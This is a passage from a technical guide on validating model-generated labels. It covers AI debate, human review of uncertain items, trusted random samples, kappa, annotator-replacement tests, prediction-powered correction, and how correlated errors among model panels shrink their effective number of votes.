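Small projects can use escalation too. *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP* (Honnibal, 2026) describes a workflow from Explosion, an annotation software company, for marking names in text, such as those of people, companies or software tools. Three to five open-weight models label the text separately, and a coding assistant adds rules and word lists. A statistical method from 1979 then estimates how reliable each source is from the pattern of agreement, and gives every possible label a probability. People answer yes-or-no questions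 about uncertain cases, the program recalculates the probabilities, and people review whatever is still unclear.

Before any human review, the combined labels were as good as GPT-5.6 Sol's on one task and better on the other, at a twenty-fifth of the running cost. After 10 to 20 minutes of human work on the most uncertain examples, they contained 50% to 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both datasets were small, and Explosion has an interest in promoting the workflow because it runs on the company's own platform. Still, this is the most recent evidence that a little well-directed human work can improve labels more than using a better model, even without debate. Honnibal warns that the statistical method can give mixed results without any trusted labels, and recommends making some.

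### Whether reviewers should read the debate

The debate could save a reviewer time by pointing to the sentence in dispute. It could also talk the reviewer into a mistake.

In Ban and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers judged disputed passages more accurately when they saw the debate. Those who saw only the passage, the question and its known answers had a balanced accuracy of 87.3%, while those who also saw the debate reached 92%, improving on both relevant and irrelevant passages. They also agreed with one another more, though agreement alone would be weak evidence that the debate helped.

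Any of these workers could have passed the quality checks by marking everything as relevant. One in ten of their tasks was a test with a known answer, and they had to pass every test, but the right answer was always "relevant". Tests should also include irrelevant items, and some should pair a persuasive argument with the wrong label.

Reading a debate is less reliable when reviewers have no source to check. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people became more accurate after reading a debate but still got many questions wrong. Their confident answers were right more often. In one pooled sample of participants who had read a debate on their question, 74% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% of all answers. A project could therefore ask reviewers how sure they are and send doubtful items to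 a second person. Group discussion after the debate did not raise accuracy, so independent votes are the cheaper choice.

Reviewers should see both sides of a disputed item. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or advice from a single AI. People judged more accurately after a debate. When the single adviser argued against what people already believed, people's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among those who started with mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. A project that shows reviewers a model's label and the reasons for it gives them this kind of one-sided advice.

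Stronger models may make the problem worse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was better than expert human persuaders at changing people's minds in text conversations. The main experiment was about political opinions, where no answer is correct, so it doesn't show that AI can talk a careful reader out of what a passage plainly says. The finding is still a good reason to give reviewers the full source, which could have kept the judge of the Tangier debate from believing a false claim about who was speaking.

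A project can measure how reading a debate affects its own reviewers. They label an item from the source alone, then read the debate and label it again, and the project keeps both answers. On items with trusted labels, the project can count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. If more changed from right to wrong, reviewers should work from the source alone.

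## Checking the labels against a sample with trusted answers

Reviewing a random selection of the items that models agree on reveals errors that escalation misses. A trusted sample, which people label with special care, extends that check to the whole dataset.

### How to build the sample

The project draws the sample at random from everything it has labelled, including the easy items that no model disputed. Hand-picked samples tend to include too many interesting cases, and a sample of only disputed items would make the labels look far less accurate than they are.

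Two or three people who know the subject then label each item separately, using the source and the written guidelines. Where they differ, they compare reasons and settle on a label if they can. If they can't, the item has no trusted answer, and the project should report how many such items there are instead of forcing a label on them.

The people labelling the trusted sample should not see the machine labels or read the debates until they have finished, because labels that a model has influenced make that model look more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 test cases for code quality. A model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so agreement on those cases was only between models. The paper lists this as a weakness.

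The sample also has to stay out of the labelling process. If someone reads the mistakes on the sample and rewrites the prompt to fix them, the next score on the same items will be too high. The simplest remedy is to draw two samples, one for improving the prompt and one used only for the final score.

Even careful people make mistakes, so some trusted labels may be wrong. If 3% of them are, a perfect labeller scores 97%. A fresh reviewer can recheck the items where the model's label differs from the trusted one, mixed with some items where the two match so that the recheck doesn't favour the model.

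### How many items it takes

To estimate accuracy within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a project needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

items, where p is the accuracy it expects. For an expected accuracy of 95% and a margin of two percentage points,

n = 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 457

Labeling this sample costs about $6,500 at $14.25 an item for three experts, less than 1% of the $712,500 it would cost to have them label all 50,000 items. At the pace of the *TofuEval* linguists, the sample would cost about $78,000. The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the full dataset, so 457 items would also be enough for five million labels. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many items. If accuracy turns out to be 80% instead of 95%, the same 457 items give a margin of 3.7 points.

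A sample without errors doesn't prove that the labels are perfect. If 1% of all labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If all 300 labels checked are correct, a team can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1%. A set of 50,000 labels could still contain nearly 500 errors.

These numbers apply to the sample as a whole. If a tenth of the comments are in Spanish, a sample of 457 will contain about 46 Spanish comments. Accuracy could be 80% on those and nearly 97% on the rest, and the overall figure would still be 95%. A project that cares about a particular language, topic or group of writers has to sample extra items from that category.

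### When a rare class is mostly wrong

Overall accuracy can hide a useless set of labels. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 comments are toxic, and the machine labels turn out like this:

| | Really toxic | Really not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Machine says "toxic" | 300 | 245 |
| Machine says "not toxic" | 700 | 48,755 |

The model labels 49,055 comments correctly, or 98.1%, but it misses 70% of the toxic ones, and 45% of the comments it labels toxic are harmless. A program that labelled every comment "not toxic" would be 98% accurate.

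A random sample of 457 would contain only about nine toxic comments. If the machine labelled three of them correctly, its true recall could be anywhere from 7% to 70%. The project can narrow this range by sampling each machine label separately. It might check 200 of the 545 comments labelled "toxic" and 1,000 of the 49,455 labelled "not toxic". The second group should turn up about 14 toxic comments, which represent roughly 690 in the full set. Because this sample contains a much larger share of "toxic" labels than the full set, raw error counts would be misleading, and the project has to scale each group's results to the group's real size. The estimated range for recall would then be about 20% to 45%, which is enough to show that the labels miss most toxic comments.

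The opposite mistake is to test on a set with too many of the rare items. Scale, a company that sells training data, built a debate system to check expert answers to very hard questions. Two models solve the problem separately and debate if they disagree with each other or with the submitted answer, and a third model decides. In the company's most advanced dataset, the system caught 82% of the wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. It also mistakenly flagged more of the right answers, by 29 percentage points on average.

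Scale had balanced its test sets so that half the answers were wrong. If the two figures were both true at once, the system would catch 410 of 500 wrong answers in such a set and flag at least 145 of 500 right ones, so up to 74% of its warnings would be correct. The share would be lower if only 9% of answers were wrong, which is how many Scale's human reviewers flagged before the company added the system. Among 1,000 answers, the system would then catch 74 of the 90 wrong ones and flag at least 264 of the 910 right ones, so at most 22% of its warnings would be correct. The system may still be worthwhile for Scale, which says it cares most about keeping wrong answers from customers, but someone has to review the false alarms.

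### What kappa can and cannot show

Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would happen by chance, exposes the problem with the toxic comments. The machine and the trusted labels match on 98.11% of items. Given how rarely each says "toxic", they would match on 96.95% by chance:

κ = (0.9811 − 0.9695) / (1 − 0.9695) ≈ 0.38

The program that always answers "not toxic" gets a kappa of 0. Reporting kappa next to accuracy is therefore a cheap precaution.

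Kappa can also be misleading when one class is rare. Suppose 1% of comments are toxic and two annotators each label 99% of comments correctly, with independent mistakes. Their kappa is only 0.49, because each annotator makes about as many mistakes as there are toxic comments. Two mediocre annotators could get the same kappa on another task, so no fixed threshold separates good labels from bad.

A high kappa also doesn't rule out shared mistakes. For example, a model and an annotator might both label 100 summary sentences, 30 of which are inconsistent with the interview, including 12 that round a figure the guidelines say must be exact. If both accept the rounded figures and label everything else correctly, their kappa is 1, but both have missed 12 of the 30 inconsistent sentences, or 40%.

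### The alternative annotator test

Some projects have several competent annotators but no trusted labels. For these projects, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether using a model is at least as good as recruiting another annotator of the same kind.

The test needs at least three annotators who label the same random items, usually 50 to 100. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label 100 comments, and the model labels them too. The project first compares Ana with the model, using Ben's and Chloe's labels as the standard. On each comment, the one that matches more of those two labels wins. If Ben, Chloe and the model label a comment "toxic" and Ana labels it "not toxic", the model wins that comment. If Ana and the model give the same label, they tie.

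Say that they tie on 80 comments, the model wins 12 and Ana wins 8. The model is at least as good as Ana on 92% of comments, and Ana is at least as good as the model on 88%. Calderon and colleagues then test whether

ρ(model) > ρ(Ana) − ε

Here each ρ is one of these shares, and ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The recommended value of ε is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. A standard t-test shows whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. With ε at 0.1, the model clearly does better than Ana.

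The project repeats the comparison with Ben set aside and then with Chloe set aside. Running three tests makes a win by luck more likely, so the project applies a correction that limits the expected share of wins that are false to 5%. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, here two of the three.

The result depends heavily on the allowance, ε. If Ana had won 12 comments and the model 8, the model would fail against her with ε at 0.1 and pass with ε at 0.2. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05. They justify the larger allowance for experts on the grounds that replacing experts saves more. A project whose mistakes could do serious harm should still choose a smaller allowance, and any project should choose its allowance before seeing the result.

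Six models from 2024 or earlier were tested on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. The exception was a dataset in which experts had picked the better of two chatbot conversations. Results also varied within a dataset. On pictures of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether the border was irregular. Each question in a labelling scheme therefore needs its own test.

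This test can also mislead when some classes are rare. In one set of summary ratings, the experts' majority gave 5 out of 5 for consistency 89% of the time. A model that always answered "5" would pass, because it would tie with the experts on almost every item. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on consistency for a similar reason. It gave as many fives as the experts did, while the stronger models gave a five only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items from rare classes.

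They also describe a version for projects with a single trusted expert. It compares how often the model and a cheaper annotator match the expert's labels, because a project must often choose between those two once the budget for the expert runs out.

### Newer models and scattered annotators

Crowd workers often label a few items and leave, so no three people have labelled the same hundred items. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapt the test to this situation. Their program draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how the agreement changes. It repeats this hundreds of times with different random draws. The model passes if agreement reliably falls by no more than a tenth of the existing disagreement. For example, if the annotators' agreement is 0.60, it may fall no lower than 0.56.

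The 18 models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. Using the best of up to five prompting methods for each model raised the number to 95, though extra attempts also give a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the annotators' agreement was 0.90 and replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it to 0.57. This shows that even strong models of 2026 can fail badly where people find the answer obvious. When a model passed with 300 items, about 100 were usually enough.

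Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one dataset, a collection of small photographs with known right answers. The average annotator was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is meaningless when the annotators barely agree, because a model's labels can then do little to lower the agreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

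Neither test can detect a mistake that the annotators share. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets a perfect score by always giving the annotators' majority label. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all accept $10 billion as close enough to $10.6 billion, a model that correctly labels the figure wrong loses the comparison. A pass means the model can replace these annotators, so researchers who doubt their annotators need a sample with trusted answers.

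### Correcting a total with a small sample

Some projects need a proportion or an average, such as the share of a platform's comments that are toxic, but don't need to know which individual labels are right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) show in *Prediction-Powered Inference* how a few hundred human labels can correct an estimate based on many thousands of machine labels.

Suppose the machine labels 50,000 comments and calls 30% of them toxic. People label a separate random sample of 500 and find that 26% are toxic, while the machine says 31% for the same 500. The machine overstates the share by five points, so the project subtracts five points from the overall figure:

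corrected share = 30% − (31% − 26%) = 25%

This result also beats the plain 26% from the human labels, because it makes use of the other 50,000 comments. Its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(V₁ / n + V₂ / N)

where n is the size of the human sample, N is the number of other items, V₁ is the variance of the machine's errors on the sample and V₂ is the variance of the machine labels. V₂ hardly counts because N is so large. Say that the machine wrongly called 35 of the 500 comments toxic and missed 10 toxic ones. V₁ is then 0.0875, and the margin is 2.6 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of 3.8 points, and it would take about 1,070 of them to reach 2.6.

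Poor machine labels can make the estimate less precise. If the machine had mislabelled 30% of the sample, the margin of error would grow to 4.8 points, and the project would do better to ignore the machine labels. *PPI++* (2023) presents a method that weights the two estimates automatically, relying less on the machine labels the worse they are.

The method assumes that the sample is random and that nobody has used it to build or tune the labeller. It also corrects only the total. The sample shows that the labeller marked about five too many comments in every hundred as "toxic", but it doesn't show which labels are wrong, so a student model trained on the 50,000 labels would still learn from all the wrong ones.

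### Using machine labels to measure another model

Evaluators often score models against labels generated by other models. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems treat a judge model's verdicts as ground truth or apply rough fixes, such as averaging over several prompts.

An imperfect judge squeezes scores towards the middle. Suppose it recognises 90% of right answers as right and 80% of wrong answers as wrong. A model whose answers are right 90% of the time will appear to score

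0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

and a model that is right half the time will appear to score 0.55. A gap of 40 points has shrunk to 28. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works out where the error changes direction, which for this judge is at a true score of about 67%. Weaker models look too good and stronger ones too bad. A project can undo the distortion if it knows the judge's two rates, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both from a small set of trusted labels. The closer the judge is to guessing, the larger this set has to be.

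*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a model-generated answer key can even reverse a ranking when the new model is good enough. In an example with 100 yes-or-no questions, the labeller gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 and fifteen more. When a model and the labeller are both wrong, they give the same answer, so the key marks the model correct. A therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95 and B scores 80 + 5 = 85, although B answers ten more questions correctly. In a realistic test, Llama 3 70B labelled a broad set of exam questions with 79% accuracy, and the order of the ten best models changed considerably.

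High agreement with people does little to prevent errors in models' scores. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that gives the correct label 95% of the time can misstate a model's score by up to five points in either direction. If the leading models differ by one or two points, only agreement with the correct labels above 99% would guarantee the correct ranking.

Correcting the scores with a human sample solves this problem, but it saves less work than one might hope. The saving depends on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. At best, each human label then counts for

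1 / (1 − r²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates. Each human label then counts for at most two, so the judge saves at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives.

A typical saving is smaller. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the judge catches 50 of the wrong answers but also flags 50 right ones. The model and the judge are then both right 90% of the time. This makes r² about 0.2, so the judge saves about a fifth of the human labels. Only people can tell which of its 100 objections are correct. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot replies, the saving exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped a little, but the saving still did not exceed half for models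 stronger than the judge.

The same limit applies to checking debate labels with a second model. If the checker is no more accurate than the debate, the project still needs at least half of the human sample. The limit does not apply where checking is much easier than answering, as it may be when the checker has a source that the answering model lacked. Better judges would therefore help, but the human sample is so small that halving it saves a project only a few thousand dollars.

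### An audit of Amazon's demonstration

The AWS post that proposed debate as a source of ground truth reports scores for four ways of choosing between two summaries of an interview. Mistral 7B, a small model, was the judge in all four. The scores measure how often the judge chose the same summary after the two swapped places, not whether its choice was correct.

A judge that always picks the wrong summary would score 100% on this measure. The scores do put limits on the real accuracy, because each interview had exactly one correct summary. If the judge changes its choice after the swap, it is right once and wrong once. If it keeps its choice, it is right both times or wrong both times. With debate, the judge kept its choice for seven of the ten interviews. Its accuracy over both orders was therefore somewhere between

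(0 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 15% and (7 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 85%

The table gives the same calculation for each method, along with the judge's choice in the printed answer about General Motors.

| Method | What the judge read besides the summaries | Same choice after the swap | Possible accuracy | Choice on the General Motors item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | Nothing | 1 of 10 | 45–55% | $10.6 billion (right) |
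| Expert judge | The interview | 4 of 10 | 30–70% | $10.6 billion (right) |
| Consultancy | One model's case for one summary | 5 of 10 | 25–75% | $10 billion (wrong) |
| Debate | Both debaters' arguments | 7 of 10 | 15–85% | $10 billion (wrong) |

The ranges overlap so much that any of the four methods could have been the most accurate. On the only item for which Ray prints the verdicts, the two methods with the lowest scores chose the right summary and the two with the highest scores chose the wrong one. One item proves little, but it shows that consistency and accuracy can diverge.

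The low scores reflect the judge more than the methods. Choosing at random would produce the same choice twice for about five interviews in ten. The naive judge made the same choice twice for only one in ten, which suggests that it mostly chose by position. Even with access to the interview, the judge was no more consistent than random choice.

Ten interviews are also too few to show that debate does better than the expert judge. Debate's seven out of ten has a 95% interval of about 35% to 93%, and the expert judge's four out of ten has one of about 12% to 74%. Both methods used the same interviews, which makes the comparison fairer, but even in the case most favourable to debate, chance alone would produce a gap this large in one direction or the other about one time in four. Ray mentions that debate came out ahead in many repeated runs, but those runs used the same ten interviews, so they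 show only that the result is stable for those ten.

The test also differed between methods. For debate, Ray also had the two debaters switch sides in the second run, so the judge read new arguments as well as a new order.

Consistency is still worth measuring. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a very small model changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, while stronger models changed 12% to 15%. Across eight judges, those that changed fewer verdicts were also more accurate. Frequent changes are a good reason to reject a judge, but a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Ray could have measured accuracy directly with no extra work, since the demonstration began with one summary known to be correct and one known to be wrong for every interview.

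### Why test labels need a source of their own

If a project trained a student on 49,000 of its 50,000 debate labels and tested it on the other 1,000, the test labels would contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, and the student would score higher for having learned them. Splitting the data this way is normal practice when the labels are trusted.

Suppose the debates produce wrong labels for 100 of the 1,000 test items because they accept rounded figures, and correct labels for the rest. One student learns to reproduce every label, including the 100 errors. Another somehow learns to accept only exact figures and is right on every item.

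| | Score on the debate labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student that copies the error | 100% | 90% |
| Student without the error | 90% | 100% |

The project team would keep the worse student model and see no sign of a problem. Human labels can mislead in the same way, as they did with DeBERTa-v3, which had learned its annotators' errors.

Running a new debate for the test items doesn't help if the models and guidelines are the same. Using different models for the test is better, but they may share the original models' misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues warn that many current checks on model-generated data use language models for scoring or filtering, which introduces biases specific to those models.

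The test labels should come from people who work from the source and haven't seen the debates, or from an automatic check such as running the code. It is safest to set the test items aside before any labelling for training begins, and to remove near-copies of them from the training data. Debates about the test items also have to stay out of the training data, since a student model trained on the arguments may memorize the answer.

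## How much agreement among models proves

A trusted sample needs people who label better than the models do. A project that can't find them might rely on agreement among models instead. Even when nine models from rival companies all call a comment toxic, their agreement proves little if they would also have agreed on a wrong label.

### Condorcet's theorem and its condition

The case for trusting a majority goes back to a theorem about group decisions that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and the voters err independently. Adding voters then makes a correct majority more likely, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with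 three judges, 83.7% with five, and 90.1% with nine.

Unanimity would be stronger evidence still. If all nine judges give the same label, the probability that it is right (assuming both labels are equally common) is

0.7⁹ / (0.7⁹ + 0.3⁹) ≈ 0.9995

so only about one unanimous label in 2,000 would be wrong.

All of this depends on independence, meaning that one judge's mistake on an item does not make another judge's mistake on it more likely. Hiding the models' answers from one another does not make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that even voters who never influence each other have common causes behind their votes, such as the same evidence, concepts and distractions. Models that label an item read the same text, usually with the same prompt, and have learned from similar data. In a consensus debate they also influence one another directly,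 so a project should count their first answers.

Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where something in the text misleads them all. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A very large panel gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that, for a choice between two answers, the error rate of an ever larger panel approaches the share of items on which its members do worse than chance. If common causes make some items harder but never push the judges' accuracy below one half, the majority still approaches the correct answer, but more slowly.

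### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes expresses this overlap as a single figure. It is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs. To find the correlation for a pair, a project scores each item 1 if a judge got it wrong and 0 if the judge got it right, then correlates the two judges' scores. If two judges each get 30 of 100 items wrong, they would both be wrong on about nine items if their errors were independent, and on about 17 if the correlation were 0.4.

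For five judges with an average correlation of 0.4,

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 1.9

Ten such judges would be worth 2.2 votes, and no number of them could be worth more than 1 / 0.4 = 2.5.

Using the formula requires knowing the correct answers, because agreement alone doesn't show whether models share knowledge or mistakes. The formula also doesn't determine how often the majority is right. In the example with misleading items, the correlation is 0.19, so a huge panel is equivalent to about 5.25 independent votes. A majority of five independent judges would be right 83.7% of the time, but the huge panel's majority can't be right more than 80% of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) similarly points out that the accuracy of a three-member panel's majority also depends on how often all three members are right together.

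### Nine models, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number of votes for nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The items came from ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 human labels per item (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*). In most of the collection, the labeler reads a sentence and a statement, then decides whether the sentence makes the statement true, makes it false or leaves it open. For example, one sentence describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Of the 100 people, 93 said the sentence leaves this open.

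Kohli treated the most common human label as correct. In the main test of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members kept their own error patterns, adjusted for how much people disagreed about each item, but voted independently. That panel was right about 94% of the time.

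All nine models gave the same label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, Kohli would have expected an error rate of about 0.02%.

Different wording, reversed label order and a little randomness in the replies hardly changed the effective number of votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Giving more weight to accurate models raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same items would be worth nearly six effective votes.

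Correlation of this kind is widespread. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. This matters for schemes with many labels, because wrong votes can win a majority only if they fall on the same label. On the first leaderboard, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choice. On the second, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

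Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Stronger models may therefore make fewer errors without the remaining errors being more independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a panel that included newer models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. Two of the fifteen models scored below 60%, which explains part of the shortfall, but the majority would easily have made up for their mistakes if the models' errors had been independent.

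### Choosing a less redundant panel

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon used to check labels for 12,726 products in four languages. Each judge reads a product description and a claimed property, such as "colour: silver", and decides whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. The panel had 21 judges, made up of seven models with three prompts each, and cost about two cents a product in total.

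The errors of two judges that used the same model had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. Overall, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their majority matched the final labels on 95.0% of the products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. This comparison favours the panel, whose agreement was the reason the project accepted 89% of the final labels without human review. Money still seems better spent on different model families than on extra prompts, since three judges from three families averaged 91.8%, while one family with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

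Kohli's results are less encouraging about mixing model families. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest error correlation, at 0.60. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. The company behind a model is a poor guide to whether the model is redundant, so a project should measure error correlations on its own items.

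*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a much larger panel on ChaosNLI. Its 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes by Kohli's method, about the same as a panel of nine. Another panel of 32 was worth 1.68 votes on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

They also found that the most accurate models do not make the best panel. They examined every panel of five and of seven, and on every dataset some panels beat the panel of the most accurate models in both accuracy and diversity. Replacing at most two of its members was enough. The models removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, while the measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%. A project that copies this method should test the chosen panel on fresh items, because one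 point is only ten items in 1,000 and the search compares thousands of panels.

For labels that record opinion, Li and colleagues measured how closely the models' votes matched the split among the 100 people, and how many randomly chosen people would match it equally well. The models did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 people on the ChaosNLI items and about 1.5 people on toxicity. On these tasks, asking four people per item would show the spread of opinion better than asking 32 models.

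The number of votes a label needs is a separate choice. A project that deletes every comment labelled "toxic" might require seven votes out of nine, because a wrongful deletion does more harm than a missed insult. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) presents a way to choose this threshold from data, using votes by 28 models on four tasks. The method measures error rates and correlations separately for each true label, since models may share more mistakes on harmless comments than on toxic ones. It then predicts the loss from errors at every possible threshold.

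### When the crowd is the standard

An obvious weakness of Kohli's headline figures is that they count a model as wrong if it departs from the most common human label, even though people often disagree about these items. For the main test, Nie and colleagues had deliberately collected items on which only three of five earlier annotators agreed. They did the same for a second dataset, where one item pairs a sentence about a person gliding under a huge parachute with the statement that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people called the statement true and fifty said that the sentence leaves it open. Because the scoring rule still has to count one of these answers as wrong, it measures conformity on items like this.

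*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows how common such cases are. Four annotators labelled 500 items from the dataset Kohli used for the main test and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons without seeing who had written them. Counting only labels whose annotators still accepted their own reasons, items had 1.5 valid labels on average. But 37.6% of the items had at least one label that its own annotator later rejected. Disagreement among people therefore includes both different reasonable readings and mistakes.

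The 51 items on which all nine of Kohli's models were "wrong" are consistent with this. Of these, 36 came from the one-third of items that people disagreed about most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the same label as the panel.

Mistakes in an answer key can also make independent judges look redundant. Suppose nine judges are each right on 95% of yes-or-no items and err independently, but the key is wrong on 5% of the items. Whenever the key is wrong, nearly all the judges are marked wrong together. The measured correlation between their errors is then 0.45, so the panel appears to be worth about two independent votes, even though the judges' actual errors are uncorrelated.

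Kohli's other tests remove parts of the problem. The nine models were worth 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. They were worth 2.48 on AlphaNLI, which Nie and colleagues relabelled in full without selecting for disagreement. The AlphaNLI task is to choose which of two events better explains a change, such as whether a house is in a mess because of a burglar or because a husband closed the window. On RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot replies with answers fixed in advance, the models were worth 1.99 votes.

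Errors in the answer key could also have lowered these numbers, but they can't easily explain why a panel does worse than its best member. If the judges erred independently, the majority would almost always pick the true answer, and no single judge could match even a faulty key much more often than the majority did.

| Study | Judges | Task | Effective votes | Majority | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
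| Kohli | 9 | Sentence pairs chosen for disagreement | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli | 9 | AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli | 9 | RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | Legal questions | – | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | Product descriptions | 2.6 | 95.0% | 92.1% |

On RewardBench and the legal questions, the best judge beat the majority vote by several points, so the models must have shared real mistakes. A project can't just use the best judge, because it needs trusted labels to find out which judge is best.

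The objection therefore does not overturn the finding that many models are worth only two or three votes, although the exact figures are uncertain. The 9.1% error rate on unanimous labels does not apply to factual items. The rate for those could be much lower, and a project has to measure it.

When models disagree with a careful answer key, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and they made many of the same confident errors. The models may have read the criteria too literally, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, but the data were not enough to tell which.

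### Checking labels when people are less reliable than the models

On long or technical items, the available human annotators may make more mistakes than the models. In that case, an annotator's disagreement with a unanimous panel of models is weak evidence that the panel is wrong, and a project needs checks that don't depend on a person's unaided judgment.

Project staff can test the models by planting errors. For example, they might change $10.6 billion to $10 billion in a correct summary of the General Motors interview, then put the item back among the others. They know the right label because they made the change. If the models catch 180 of 200 such changes, they catch about 90% of that kind of error. This estimate doesn't depend on how well people would have done on the same items.

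Planted errors can be faulty themselves. Scarinci and colleagues' products came from a generator that deliberately gave some of them a false property, such as the color black for a stand whose description says silver. Only 79.3% of the labels that marked a property as false held up after checking. In many of the other cases, the text did not settle whether the property was false. Making a small edit by hand or with a simple program is safer than asking a model to invent a mistake. Planted errors also tend to be easier to spot than natural ones, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues note, so the catch rate probably overstates how many natural errors would be caught. They also leave out any kind of error that nobody has thought of.

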